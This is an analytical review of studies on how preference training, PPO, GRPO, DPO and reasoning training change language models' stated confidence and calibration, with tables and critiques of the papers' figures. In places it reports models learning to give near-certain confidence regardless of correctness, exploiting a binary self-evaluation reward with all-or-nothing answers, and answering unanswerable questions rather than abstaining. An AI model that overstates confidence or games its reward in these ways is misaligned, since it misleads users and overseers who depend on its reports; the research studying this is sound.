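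Sampling several answers improved the ranking. One method weights each answer by its stated confidence. If three samples give Paris at 0.9, Paris at 0.8 and Rome at 0.9, the combined confidence in Paris is 1.7/2.6, or 0.65. Counting the samples equally gives 2/3, or 0.67. When stated values are this close together, nearly all the information comes from how often the samples agree.

### What reward models prefer

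*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* first compared released models before and after preference training. Llama3-8B after PPO and Tulu 2 7B after DPO mostly gave top confidence scores on a scale from 0 to 10, while their fine-tuned predecessors used more of the scale. To find out why, the researchers tested reward models using RewardBench, which pairs preferred responses with rejected ones. They added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the end of each response, with a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. They then compared the rewards for copies of the same response that differed only in this number.

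The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the response was preferred or rejected. This is reasonable for a preferred response, but for a rejected one it rewards misplaced certainty. When the researchers gave the rejected response high confidence and the preferred response low confidence, the models chose the rejected response much more often than they had without stated confidence. A model trained with DPO, which can serve as a reward model through its probabilities, had the same bias. The bias was weaker without the instruction explaining the confidence scale.

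Even a weak reward bias toward high stated confidence can have a large effect, because two responses that are identical except for the confidence number differ in reward only because of that number. The researchers started PPO training of Llama3-8B with a KL penalty weight of 0.01. At that weight, the formula for the optimal policy implies that a reward advantage of 0.02 for the high number would add 2 to its log-odds, multiplying its odds by more than seven.

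This cause applies only to learned rewards. A binary correctness reward does not depend on stated confidence, so if stated confidence rises under one, something else must be the cause.

The source of the reward models' bias is less clear. Preference data sets generally contain no numerical confidence scores, so the models must have extended some other pattern to the numbers. Human raters may prefer assertive prose. Or low confidence may tend to accompany poor answers in ordinary text, so that a reward model trained to penalize poor answers would also penalize "Confidence: 2", even if no rater disliked hedging. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it includes no human ratings of hedged and unhedged versions of the same answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite studies in which people tended to act on wrong answers that sounded confident and to double-check right answers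 that sounded hesitant. But those studies concern users' trust, and raters could trust a confident answer more without preferring it.

### How PPO changed the stated numbers

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* also reports new runs of four versions of PPO on 20,480 prompts, starting from supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. Standard PPO used ordinary prompts. The second version kept the same reward model but added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The other two, PPO-M and PPO-C, are the paper's proposed corrections. The table averages the paper's results over six test sets for Llama3-8B when it answered without reasoning first.

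| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.5% | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Standard PPO | 54.1% | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| PPO with confidence requests | 53.8% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.54 |

If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By this estimate, standard PPO raised Llama3-8B's stated confidence by only about one point. Its accuracy rose by more, so its ECE fell on four of the six test sets, although the paper describes standard PPO as degrading calibration. That description fits Mistral-7B better, because its ECE rose on five of the six, but by less than 0.02 each time. Both models already stated very high confidence before PPO, which left little room for an increase.

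PPO with confidence requests is the most direct test of the biased reward model. Standard PPO prompts did not include a request for a confidence score, so the reward model had few if any to evaluate, and its bias could affect stated confidence only indirectly. When a quarter of the single-turn prompts included a request, Llama3-8B's estimated confidence rose to between 0.99 and 1.00 on every test set. Its AUROC fell almost to 0.5, as it would if the model wrote 10 out of 10 after nearly every answer. The reward model's bias can therefore make stated confidence useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones when it evaluates responses that include confidence scores.

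Adding the confidence requests raised Mistral-7B's estimated confidence only from 0.958 to 0.965. Mistral-7B was trained with a KL penalty five times as strong and a learning rate one-fifth as high, so sharpening theory predicts a smaller shift. Its reward model was also different and may have been less biased.

### The PPO-M and PPO-C corrections

PPO-M corrects the reward model before PPO starts. The researchers fine-tune it on response pairs with added confidence scores, using the loss

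$$-\ln \sigma\bigl(R(y_w, \text{high}) - R(y_w, \text{low})\bigr) - \ln \sigma\bigl(R(y_l, \text{low}) - R(y_l, \text{high})\bigr),$$

where $R$ is the reward, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The first term teaches the model to score a preferred response higher when it carries high confidence. The second does the opposite for a rejected response. The method needs no record of which answers are right, only the existing preferences.

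PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during training. It removes the confidence line from the response, obtains a reward $\hat r$ for the rest, and compares it with $m$, a running average of recent rewards. The final reward is

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - m)(s - 0.5),$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and $w$ is set to 2. With that setting the formula simplifies to $r = m + 2s(\hat r - m)$, so stated confidence works like a stake in a bet. If the average is 1 and a response earns 3, the final reward is 5 at full confidence and 1 at zero confidence. If the response earns −1, full confidence lowers the reward to −3 and zero confidence raises it to 1.

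Both corrections lowered the ECE without much change in accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the ECE was 0.173 with standard PPO, 0.121 with PPO-M and 0.046 with PPO-C. On GSM8K, where Llama3-8B got only about 11% of answers right without reasoning, the ECE was 0.884 with standard PPO, 0.839 with PPO-M and 0.803 with PPO-C, so the model remained severely overconfident.

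The AUROC of PPO-M and PPO-C stayed close to that of standard PPO, which suggests that the corrections mostly lowered stated confidence and did little to improve the ranking of answers. Neither method gives the highest reward for an honest probability. PPO-C's reward is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so a response that is likely to beat the average by even a little gets the most reward at full confidence, and one likely to fall short gets the most at zero. PPO-M has a similar cutoff at 0.5. If a response has probability $p$ of being the preferred one, the loss is lowest when the reward for high confidence minus the reward for low confidence equals the log-odds of $p$, so high confidence gets more reward whenever $p$ is above 0.5. Scoring the stated confidence with a proper scoring rule would avoid this, but it requires knowing whether the answer is right.

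The researchers also added the PPO-M loss to DPO and used it to continue training a Mistral-7B model that had already been through DPO. The average ECE on the same six test sets, again without reasoning, fell from 0.40 to 0.26. However, ordinary DPO on the same response pairs, without confidence scores, lowered it to 0.32, so about half of the improvement came from the additional training data. The confidence terms had more effect on the ranking, with an average AUROC of 0.61 when they were included and 0.54 when they were not. The fall in ECE after ordinary DPO also suggests that preference training does not always inflate stated confidence and can reduce it.

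### Answers presented as the model's own

Stated confidence in a chat model also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three open families, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. For each MMLU question, they placed each of the four options either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. They measured confidence with P(True), a percentage, and one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

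The table shows how much higher confidence and ECE were when the answer was in the model's turn. The last column gives the result for GPT-5.2, a proprietary model from OpenAI.

| Way of asking | Confidence, average of six open models | ECE, average of six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(True) | +15.8 points | +0.098 | +7.6 points |
| Percentage | +18.1 points | +0.179 | +11.2 points |
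| Phrase | +26.8 points | +0.261 | +22.2 points |

Confidence was higher in the model's own answers than in the user's for every open model and every way of asking. The gap varied widely, from 1.5 points when Llama 3.1 70B gave percentages to 46.1 points when Qwen3 30B used phrases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this effect "ownership bias" and contrast it with sycophancy, a chat model's tendency to agree with the user, which would have produced higher confidence in the user's answers.

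The prompts differed in wording as well as in the position of the answer. For percentages and phrases, the question changed from whether "the answer" was correct to whether "your answer" was, which may explain part of the larger gaps. To get each percentage, the researchers scored every value from 0 to 100, corrected each score for the model's general preference for that value, and took the value with the highest corrected score, rather than having the model write a number freely.

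More importantly, the models had not chosen their "own" answers on MMLU. The post-trained models in this study answered between 58% and 83% of the questions correctly, while a random option is right 25% of the time. It would therefore be sensible for a model to have higher confidence in an answer from its own turn if it had really produced that answer. In this test, the higher confidence is an error because every wrong option is also placed in the model's turn.

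The effect also appeared when the models judged a single answer without a list of options. On GSM8K, the average gap was 10 to 20 points, depending on how the researchers asked. It was 8 to 11 points on TruthfulQA and 7 to 20 points on MMLU questions without options. The expected calibration error was higher for answers in the model's turn on all three.

### How much the chat format contributes

The same study is a better test of the chat template than the comparison by Huang and colleagues, because its base and post-trained models received the same plain prompt. The values below are average ECEs on MMLU for the six model pairs.

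| Model and prompt | Token probability | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base, plain prompt | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Post-trained, chat template, answer in model's turn | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Post-trained, chat template, answer in user's turn | not tested | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

Most of the rise in ECE was present without the template, which accounted for 17% of the rise for token probabilities, 28% for percentages, 30% for phrases and 8% for P(True). Huang and colleagues attributed a larger share to the template, but they counted only errors above a confidence threshold, so a small shift in confidence could change their counts a lot.

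The chat format gave a lower expected calibration error than the plain prompt when the answer was in the user's turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend copying a model's answer into a user message before asking how likely it is to be right, which requires no retraining.

The recommendation is easy to try, but it probably helps less than the MMLU figures suggest. Each question has exactly one correct option out of four, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. Their sum averaged 198% to 315% when the options were in the model's turn, and 135% to 243% when they were in the user's. When confidence is this inflated, almost anything that lowers it will reduce the ECE. The Brier score for percentages improved from 0.547 to 0.352, but assigning 25% to every option would have scored 0.188.

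These results reverse the ranking that Tian and colleagues found, since stated percentages had a far higher ECE than token probabilities in the same models. The two studies used different baselines, but how they asked for confidence probably matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each option in a separate prompt, so a model could assign 80% to all four. The token probabilities of the four letters can't add up to more than 100%, and asking for several guesses at once encourages a model to divide its confidence in a similar way.

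The base models already had an ECE of 0.39 for confidence stated as a percentage, compared with 0.06 for token probabilities, so much of the error in stated confidence was there before post-training. The study doesn't show whether RLHF caused the rest, because it compares base models only with finished ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the developers' reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any.

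## Training runs with right-or-wrong rewards

Researchers can isolate the effect of RLVR by training one model with a binary correctness reward and measuring its confidence on the same questions before and after. In the Tülu 3 sequence, the test questions were trivia, while the reward apparently came from other tasks. Most of the runs below train and test on the same kind of question, so accuracy usually rises. ECE often falls as a result, even in studies that conclude that RLVR harms calibration.

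### GRPO on Qwen3-8B

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The model had already been post-trained, and they ran it in its "non-thinking" mode, without a long separate chain of reasoning. They report that average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training, and positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only overconfident bins, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

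They say these PCE values are for AIME24, the 2024 problems from a difficult American school competition, but their detailed results show that the values are averages over five mathematics tests. On AIME24 alone, PCE rose from 0.431 to 0.505.

The values are for token-probability confidence, which Ma and colleagues define as the product of all the token probabilities in a response. That definition is hard to reconcile with the values, because the average token in a 1,000-token response would need a probability of about 0.9999 for the product to be 0.88. They may have averaged over tokens instead, or used only the tokens of the final answer.

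In a separate test, they asked the model to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. They also trained and tested a version on programming problems, but don't say how they measured its confidence. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests and three programming tests, recalculated from the individual results because two of the paper's own averages don't match those results.

| Task and reading of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
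| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, token probability | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.263 | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.776 → 0.749 |
| Mathematics, stated confidence | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.426 → 0.363 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
| Programming | 44.2% → 51.4% | 0.339 → 0.287 | 0.314 → 0.339 | 0.698 → 0.767 |

ECE fell in all three rows, so the evidence for worse calibration comes only from programming and from the rise in PCE for token probabilities. Some of those values can't be right. PCE leaves out some of the gaps that ECE includes, so it can never be larger than ECE, but after GRPO the token-probability PCE is larger than the ECE on all five mathematics tests.

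The average confidence also doesn't fit the reported ECE. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in that difference but not in ECE. After training, accuracy on AIME24 was 42.5%, so an average confidence of 0.98 would require an ECE of at least 0.555, but the paper gives 0.370. The confidence curve may come from other questions, such as the training problems. Even if it does describe AIME24, the average gap shrank, because confidence rose by about 10 points and accuracy by 15.

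Average stated confidence, again estimated as accuracy plus ECE, rose from 0.90 to 0.95. The GRPO prompts didn't ask for a confidence score, so this rise was a side effect of training. The model became more accurate and its ECE fell, but its stated confidence got worse at ranking answers on all five tests. The ranking ended close to chance, which made stated confidence nearly useless for finding wrong answers.

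Ma and colleagues ran GRPO on two other post-trained models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, and ECE fell in nine of the ten comparisons. In one of those nine, average confidence must have fallen too. Before training, the Llama model got no AIME25 problems right, so its ECE of 0.645 was equal to its average confidence. After training, its accuracy was 4.4% and its ECE was 0.582, so its average confidence was at most 0.626.

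Ma and colleagues also tried to repair the GRPO-trained Qwen3-8B with a small network that predicts correctness from token probabilities. Its average AUROC was only 0.575, and they conclude that RLVR distorts the model's internal representation too much for later correction to work. But the network had no access to that representation, and a score computed directly from the same token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.749. This makes it more likely that the network was a poor predictor. They don't report trying a single temperature, the correction that worked on Anthropic's RLHF models.

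### What thirty problems can show

AIME24 has only 30 problems. If a model that is overconfident throughout gets one more problem right in every sample, its accuracy rises by 3.3 points and, at the same confidence, its ECE falls by 0.033. The 0.074 rise in PCE is therefore equivalent to about two problems. Ma and colleagues sampled each problem several times, which reduces the noise from sampling but not from the choice of problems.

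Tu, Wu and colleagues estimate in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) that random seeds and sampling settings alone can move accuracy on AIME by 3 to 5 points. A change in ECE or PCE of similar size on such a test could be noise. The rise in accuracy from 27.5% to 42.5% is less likely to be noise, especially since accuracy also rose on the other four mathematics tests.

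MATH-500, another of the five tests, has 500 problems. On this test, GRPO lowered the ECE from 0.075 to 0.054 for token probabilities and from 0.115 to 0.105 for stated confidence. The test is larger, but the model may have seen its problems in pre-training. When Tu and colleagues gave the base version of Qwen3-8B only the first 80% of each problem and let it complete the rest, it reached the right answer for 52% of MATH-500 but only 3% of AIME25. A model can be confident and right about a problem it remembers, so its calibration on MATH-500 may look better than it would on new problems.

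### Fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO on the same data

Xie and colleagues at Amazon compared SFT, GRPO and DPO by training a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with each method for 1,600 steps. All three runs used the same 35,000 examples, which came from the training sets of the benchmarks they later used to test the models.

Four of the seven test tasks are classification tasks, such as choosing the topic of a news article. For these, confidence is the probability of the chosen label, rescaled so that the probabilities of the permitted labels sum to 1. The other three are GSM8K and two versions of TriviaQA, one with supporting documents and one without. For those three, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as its confidence, a variant of P(True).

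| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

GRPO lowered the ECE on all seven tasks and left the average AUROC almost unchanged. The abstract's claim that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability" is true of GRPO only in comparison with the SFT model. DPO lowered the AUROC, most of all on GSM8K, from 0.773 to 0.629, but it also lowered the average ECE.

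Alibaba had already trained the starting model with GRPO. On the four classification tasks, its average confidence was 0.985 and its accuracy was 82.0%. The new GRPO training raised these to 0.994 and 85.5%. A model this close to certainty can hardly become more overconfident, and any gain in accuracy will lower its ECE. The experiment therefore tests additional reinforcement learning on a model that was already badly overconfident, and it can't show how a first round affects a calibrated model.

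Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE after GRPO to higher accuracy. That fits the classification tasks, but on TriviaQA without documents, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points while the ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191. Their results for ten equal-sized groups of answers, sorted by confidence, show that the main change was in confidence, which fell on average from 0.72 to 0.50, slightly below the accuracy of 54%.

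The reason is probably that GRPO also rewarded the model for judging its own answers correctly. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right, "Yes" earns $q$ on average and "No" earns $1-q$. The best strategy is therefore to always say "Yes" when $q$ is above 0.5 and always say "No" when it is below. Before GRPO, confidence on TriviaQA jumped from 0.23 for a group of answers that were right 24% of the time to 0.98 for a group that were right 34% of the time. Afterwards, it jumped from 0.01 for a group that were right 44% of the time to 0.96 for a group that were right 67% of the time. GRPO had moved the jump to a range that includes 50%, the threshold for the best strategy, and had lowered confidence below the jump to almost zero.

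A right-or-wrong reward can remove overconfidence on average and still leave confidence in individual answers badly calibrated. After GRPO, answers the model rated as almost certainly wrong were right 30% of the time, and answers it rated as almost certainly right were right 79% of the time.

### Supervised fine-tuning as a repair

Xie and colleagues recommended a short round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning because the SFT model had a low ECE. For GSM8K and TriviaQA, they sampled answers from the starting model and trained on the first correct one for each question. Training on the model's own correct solutions raised GSM8K accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the solutions supplied with the dataset lowered it to 83.1%.

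They also mixed right and wrong answers and trained the model to label each one "Yes" or "No". The main difference from GRPO on these questions is that they used log loss, a proper scoring rule, whereas GRPO scored the same kind of self-evaluation task with a binary reward.

The improvement made confidence thresholds usable. In one application, the model answered TriviaQA questions from memory and retrieved documents only when its confidence was below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased retrieval only from 25% to 31% of questions, because few answers had a confidence between those values. With the SFT model, the same change increased retrieval from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the SFT model retrieved documents for 58% of questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from retrieving for every question.

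The evidence for the repair is more limited than the recommendation suggests. Xie and colleagues tested it only on benchmarks whose training sets they had used, so it may not work on other questions. They applied it to the released model, not to their own GRPO-trained copy, and they have no measurements of the released model from before Alibaba's reinforcement learning. They can therefore show that SFT improved calibration, but not that it reversed a calibration loss caused by reinforcement learning.

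*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) finds that GRPO improves accuracy more than SFT but leaves models overconfident, while SFT makes them much better calibrated, even on tasks outside the training data. The models were already overconfident before GRPO began, giving a high probability to the token that expressed the decision in nearly every sampled response. GRPO couldn't correct this because it had few responses with moderate confidence to reinforce.

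### Why the runs disagree about ECE

The change in ECE depends largely on whether the test resembles the training problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes an RLVR run by Damani and colleagues in which the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on the kind of question used in training but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on other question sets. Accuracy rose by 23 points on the first kind and by less than one point on the others. This explains the difference in ECE, because the sum of accuracy and ECE rose from 0.93 to 1.00 in both cases.

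That pattern also explains why ECE fell in Ma and colleagues' runs while confident trivia errors increased during Tülu 3's RLVR stage. Mathematics training raised accuracy on mathematics, which more than offset any increase in confidence. On unrelated trivia, a general increase in confidence would have come without a comparable gain in accuracy. If so, tests on the trained task will tend to make RLVR look harmless, and users who ask about other subjects will see more of the calibration loss.

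The starting model's calibration also matters, and many RLVR runs begin with an already miscalibrated model. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) measures confidence by how much a model's sampled answers agree in meaning. Its three starting models had average ECEs of 0.17 to 0.26 on question-answering tasks before any RLVR.

Two studies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B come closer to testing a fresh base model, although neither gives a clear ECE before and after training. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that PPO and GRPO considerably reduced the entropy of the model's outputs. The trained models were also generally less likely than the base model to find a right answer at least once in 256 attempts. This is good evidence of sharpening, but calibration could have improved or worsened, depending on how accuracy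 changed. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO harmed calibration, but it uses the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

### Changes in ranking

In theory, a binary correctness reward should mostly preserve the order of confidences, but results vary between training runs. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, after training, token probabilities ranked answers worse on four of five mathematics tests, while AUROC, a measure of this ranking, rose on all three programming tests. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, AUROC barely changed.

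AUROC can change even if training does not change the model's confidence in any particular answer, because the set of wrong answers changes. Suppose a model gives all its right answers a confidence of 0.9, half its wrong answers 0.9 and the other half 0.5. Its AUROC is 0.75. Suppose training then corrects only the errors at 0.5, which were the easiest to detect, and the model gives the corrected answers a confidence of 0.9. The model is now more accurate, but its AUROC falls to 0.5 because the remaining errors all have the same confidence as the right answers.

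Average probabilities are a less reliable measure of the same thing. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that GRPO made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more confident and narrowed the difference in average probability between right and wrong responses. The paper treats the smaller difference as miscalibration, but the result is consistent with sharpening and doesn't show that the model lost information about which responses were wrong. For example, if two answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, tripling their log-odds raises the probabilities to 0.999 and 0.93, which shrinks the difference from 0.20 to 0.07 without changing their order.

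The two entropy studies also differ on what causes the sharpening. When Zhu, Xia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only by penalizing wrong responses, its entropy stayed close to the base model's. In *Revisiting Entropy*, similar training still raised the average probability of both right and wrong responses from the Llama model. The models and training details differ, so reinforcing right answers may be the main cause of sharpening in one setup but not the only cause in general.

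### Answering instead of abstaining

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested whether right-or-wrong rewards make models abstain less often. They trained four models, two of them base models, with PPO. They used the same collection of competition problems as Ma and colleagues, and told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

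Their three test sets contain only unanswerable questions: 600 word problems, 1,032 factual questions and 246 competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had altered, for example by removing a necessary condition. After training, all four models refused less often on all three sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on the word problems fell from 30% to 8%. However, the models seldom refused even before training, when their average refusal rates were between 0% and 20%.

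Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. Each cell below gives the refusal rate after ordinary training, then the rate after training with this mixture.

| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Altered competition problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 1%, 81% | 1%, 94% | 1%, 73% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, base | 0%, 4% | 16%, 35% | 0%, 1% |
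| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8%, 85% | 9%, 99% | 2%, 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0%, 79% | 1%, 70% | 0%, 75% |

The mixture worked for three of the four models. The fourth, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, learned to refuse only when unanswerable problems made up at least 30% of the training data, perhaps because it rarely produced a refusal that PPO could reward. Accuracy on answerable mathematics mostly fell by 0 to 5 points, but on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, it fell by 3 to 10. When unanswerable problems made up half the training data, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for the Llama model.

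High refusal rates on unanswerable questions don't show that the models learned when to refuse, because a model that always replied "I don't know" would score 100% on all three sets. The models lost little accuracy on answerable mathematics questions, so they weren't refusing everything there, but Song and colleagues had no answerable factual questions. The 99% refusal rate on factual questions might therefore reflect a good sense of what can't be known, or a habit of refusing anything that isn't mathematics.

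They say the models answered unanswerable questions with unjustified confidence, but they measured only whether the models answered. Their experiment is evidence that right-or-wrong rewards discourage abstention, but it doesn't show whether calibration changed.

### Calibration on questions that both models answered

Tu and colleagues measured abstention and calibration separately on factual questions. They counted the questions each model left unanswered, then calculated accuracy and ECE only on questions that every compared model had attempted. This prevents a model from looking worse only because it attempts harder questions.

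| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | ECE on shared questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| RL-Reasoning-14B | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| RL-Reasoning-32B | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
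| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

DeepSeek made the two "R1-Distill" models by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 on responses written by its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. At both sizes, nearly all of the drop in abstention is already present after this fine-tuning. The models given further reinforcement learning abstain about as often and have a slightly lower ECE, but are no more accurate. Tu and colleagues' statement that stronger RLVR models attempt far more questions is therefore misleading for the Qwen models. Reinforcement learning may still have contributed indirectly, because DeepSeek had used it to train R1.

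DeepSeek-R1 abstained less than DeepSeek-V3 but was better calibrated on the shared questions. Its accuracy was 7 points higher and its ECE 0.179 lower, so its average confidence was probably about 11 points lower. Sharpening predicts the opposite, but this isn't a before-and-after test of RLVR, because DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model rather than the chat version compared here, and used supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. It is also unclear where the confidence scores came from, since Tu and colleagues call them stated confidence when they introduce the test but elsewhere give token probabilities as their default.

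Restricting ECE to shared questions can also hide the harm done when a model stops abstaining. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 questions, each with a confidence of 0.6, and gets half of them right. After training, it answers all 100 at the same confidence, with unchanged accuracy on the original 20 and 10% accuracy on the 80 new ones. Its ECE on the shared questions stays at 0.10, but its ECE over all its answers rises from 0.10 to 0.42, and a user now sees 82 wrong answers instead of 10.

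## Released reasoning models against their non-reasoning counterparts

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. The training usually includes reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards (RLVR), or imitation of a model trained this way. When researchers ask released models to state their confidence, the reasoning models are often better calibrated than ordinary chat models. This is the opposite of what we would expect if right-or-wrong rewards damage calibration. However, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) does describe models trained with RLVR as systematically overconfident.

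### Six reasoning models and their chat counterparts

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with chat models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They compared R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and QwQ with Qwen2.5-Instruct; GLM-Z1 with GLM-4; and EXAONE-Deep with EXAONE-3.5-Instruct. The sixth comparison was between Qwen3 with its "thinking" mode on and the same model with it off.

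Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. The two factual datasets were TriviaQA and NonambigQA, a subset of Natural Questions that excludes ambiguous questions. The other four were the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two difficult multiple-choice tests. After each answer, the model chose one of ten confidence ranges, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

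The NonambigQA results are the most informative, because most of the reasoning models were less accurate there than their chat counterparts.

| Chat model → reasoning model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → OR1-Preview | 51.7% → 47.0% | 0.297 → 0.219 | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.720 → 0.759 |
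| Qwen2.5-Instruct → QwQ | 51.7% → 53.5% | 0.297 → 0.226 | 0.81 → 0.76 | 0.720 → 0.757 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct → EXAONE-Deep | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

Average confidence, estimated as accuracy plus ECE, was 5 to 13 points lower in the reasoning models, which higher accuracy can't explain. On the mathematical part of SuperGPQA, however, higher accuracy can explain the lower ECE. R1-Distill-Qwen had half the ECE of Qwen2.5-Instruct (0.115 against 0.230), but its estimated confidence was almost the same (0.71 against 0.72) and its accuracy was 11 points higher.

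The count of 33 includes ECE only for the two factual datasets. Including ECE for the other four as well lowers the count to 32, because R1-Distill-Qwen had a slightly higher ECE than Qwen2.5-Instruct on the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro.

A more serious problem is that the main results for QwQ and for Qwen3 in thinking mode are identical to three decimals on all six datasets. One set must have been copied by mistake, so six of the 36 comparisons are unreliable. A supplementary test, in which confidence was expressed only in words, has separate results for Qwen3. Thinking also lowered ECE there, from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA.

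The reasoning models' lower ECE also depends on the ten ranges. When the models wrote a bare number between 0 and 1 instead, the reasoning model had a lower ECE on NonambigQA in only one of the four pairs. In one of the other three, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE was 0.380 and Qwen2.5-Instruct's was 0.374. By the same estimate, R1-Distill-Qwen's average confidence on the same questions was 0.86 with a bare number and 0.69 with the ranges. The reasoning models still ranked their answers better in all four pairs, so their ranking advantage is more robust than their ECE advantage.

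### What the chain of thought contributes

Yoon and colleagues attribute the better calibration to what the models do in their chains of thought, such as considering alternatives and backtracking. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen is asked to name the Athenian reformer who set up the council of 500. Its answer is Cleisthenes throughout, but its confidence falls when it brings up Pericles and recovers when it rules him out.

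To test this on many questions, the researchers cut each chain of thought at every 10% of its length, from 0% to 100%, and had the model answer and state its confidence at each point. Calibration improved steadily in the reasoning models but not in the chat models. On TriviaQA, the ECE of EXAONE-Deep fell by about 0.016 with each additional 10%, while its accuracy rose by 0.006, so more than a third of the improvement may have come from better answers. On NonambigQA, its ECE fell just as fast but its accuracy rose by only 0.002 per step, so most of the change was in confidence.

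They also had GPT-4.1 edit R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, removing either hedging phrases such as "I think" or all text that didn't directly support the final answer. They then gave the edited reasoning back to R1-Distill-Qwen.

| Reasoning available to the model | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
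| Without the passage assessing its confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
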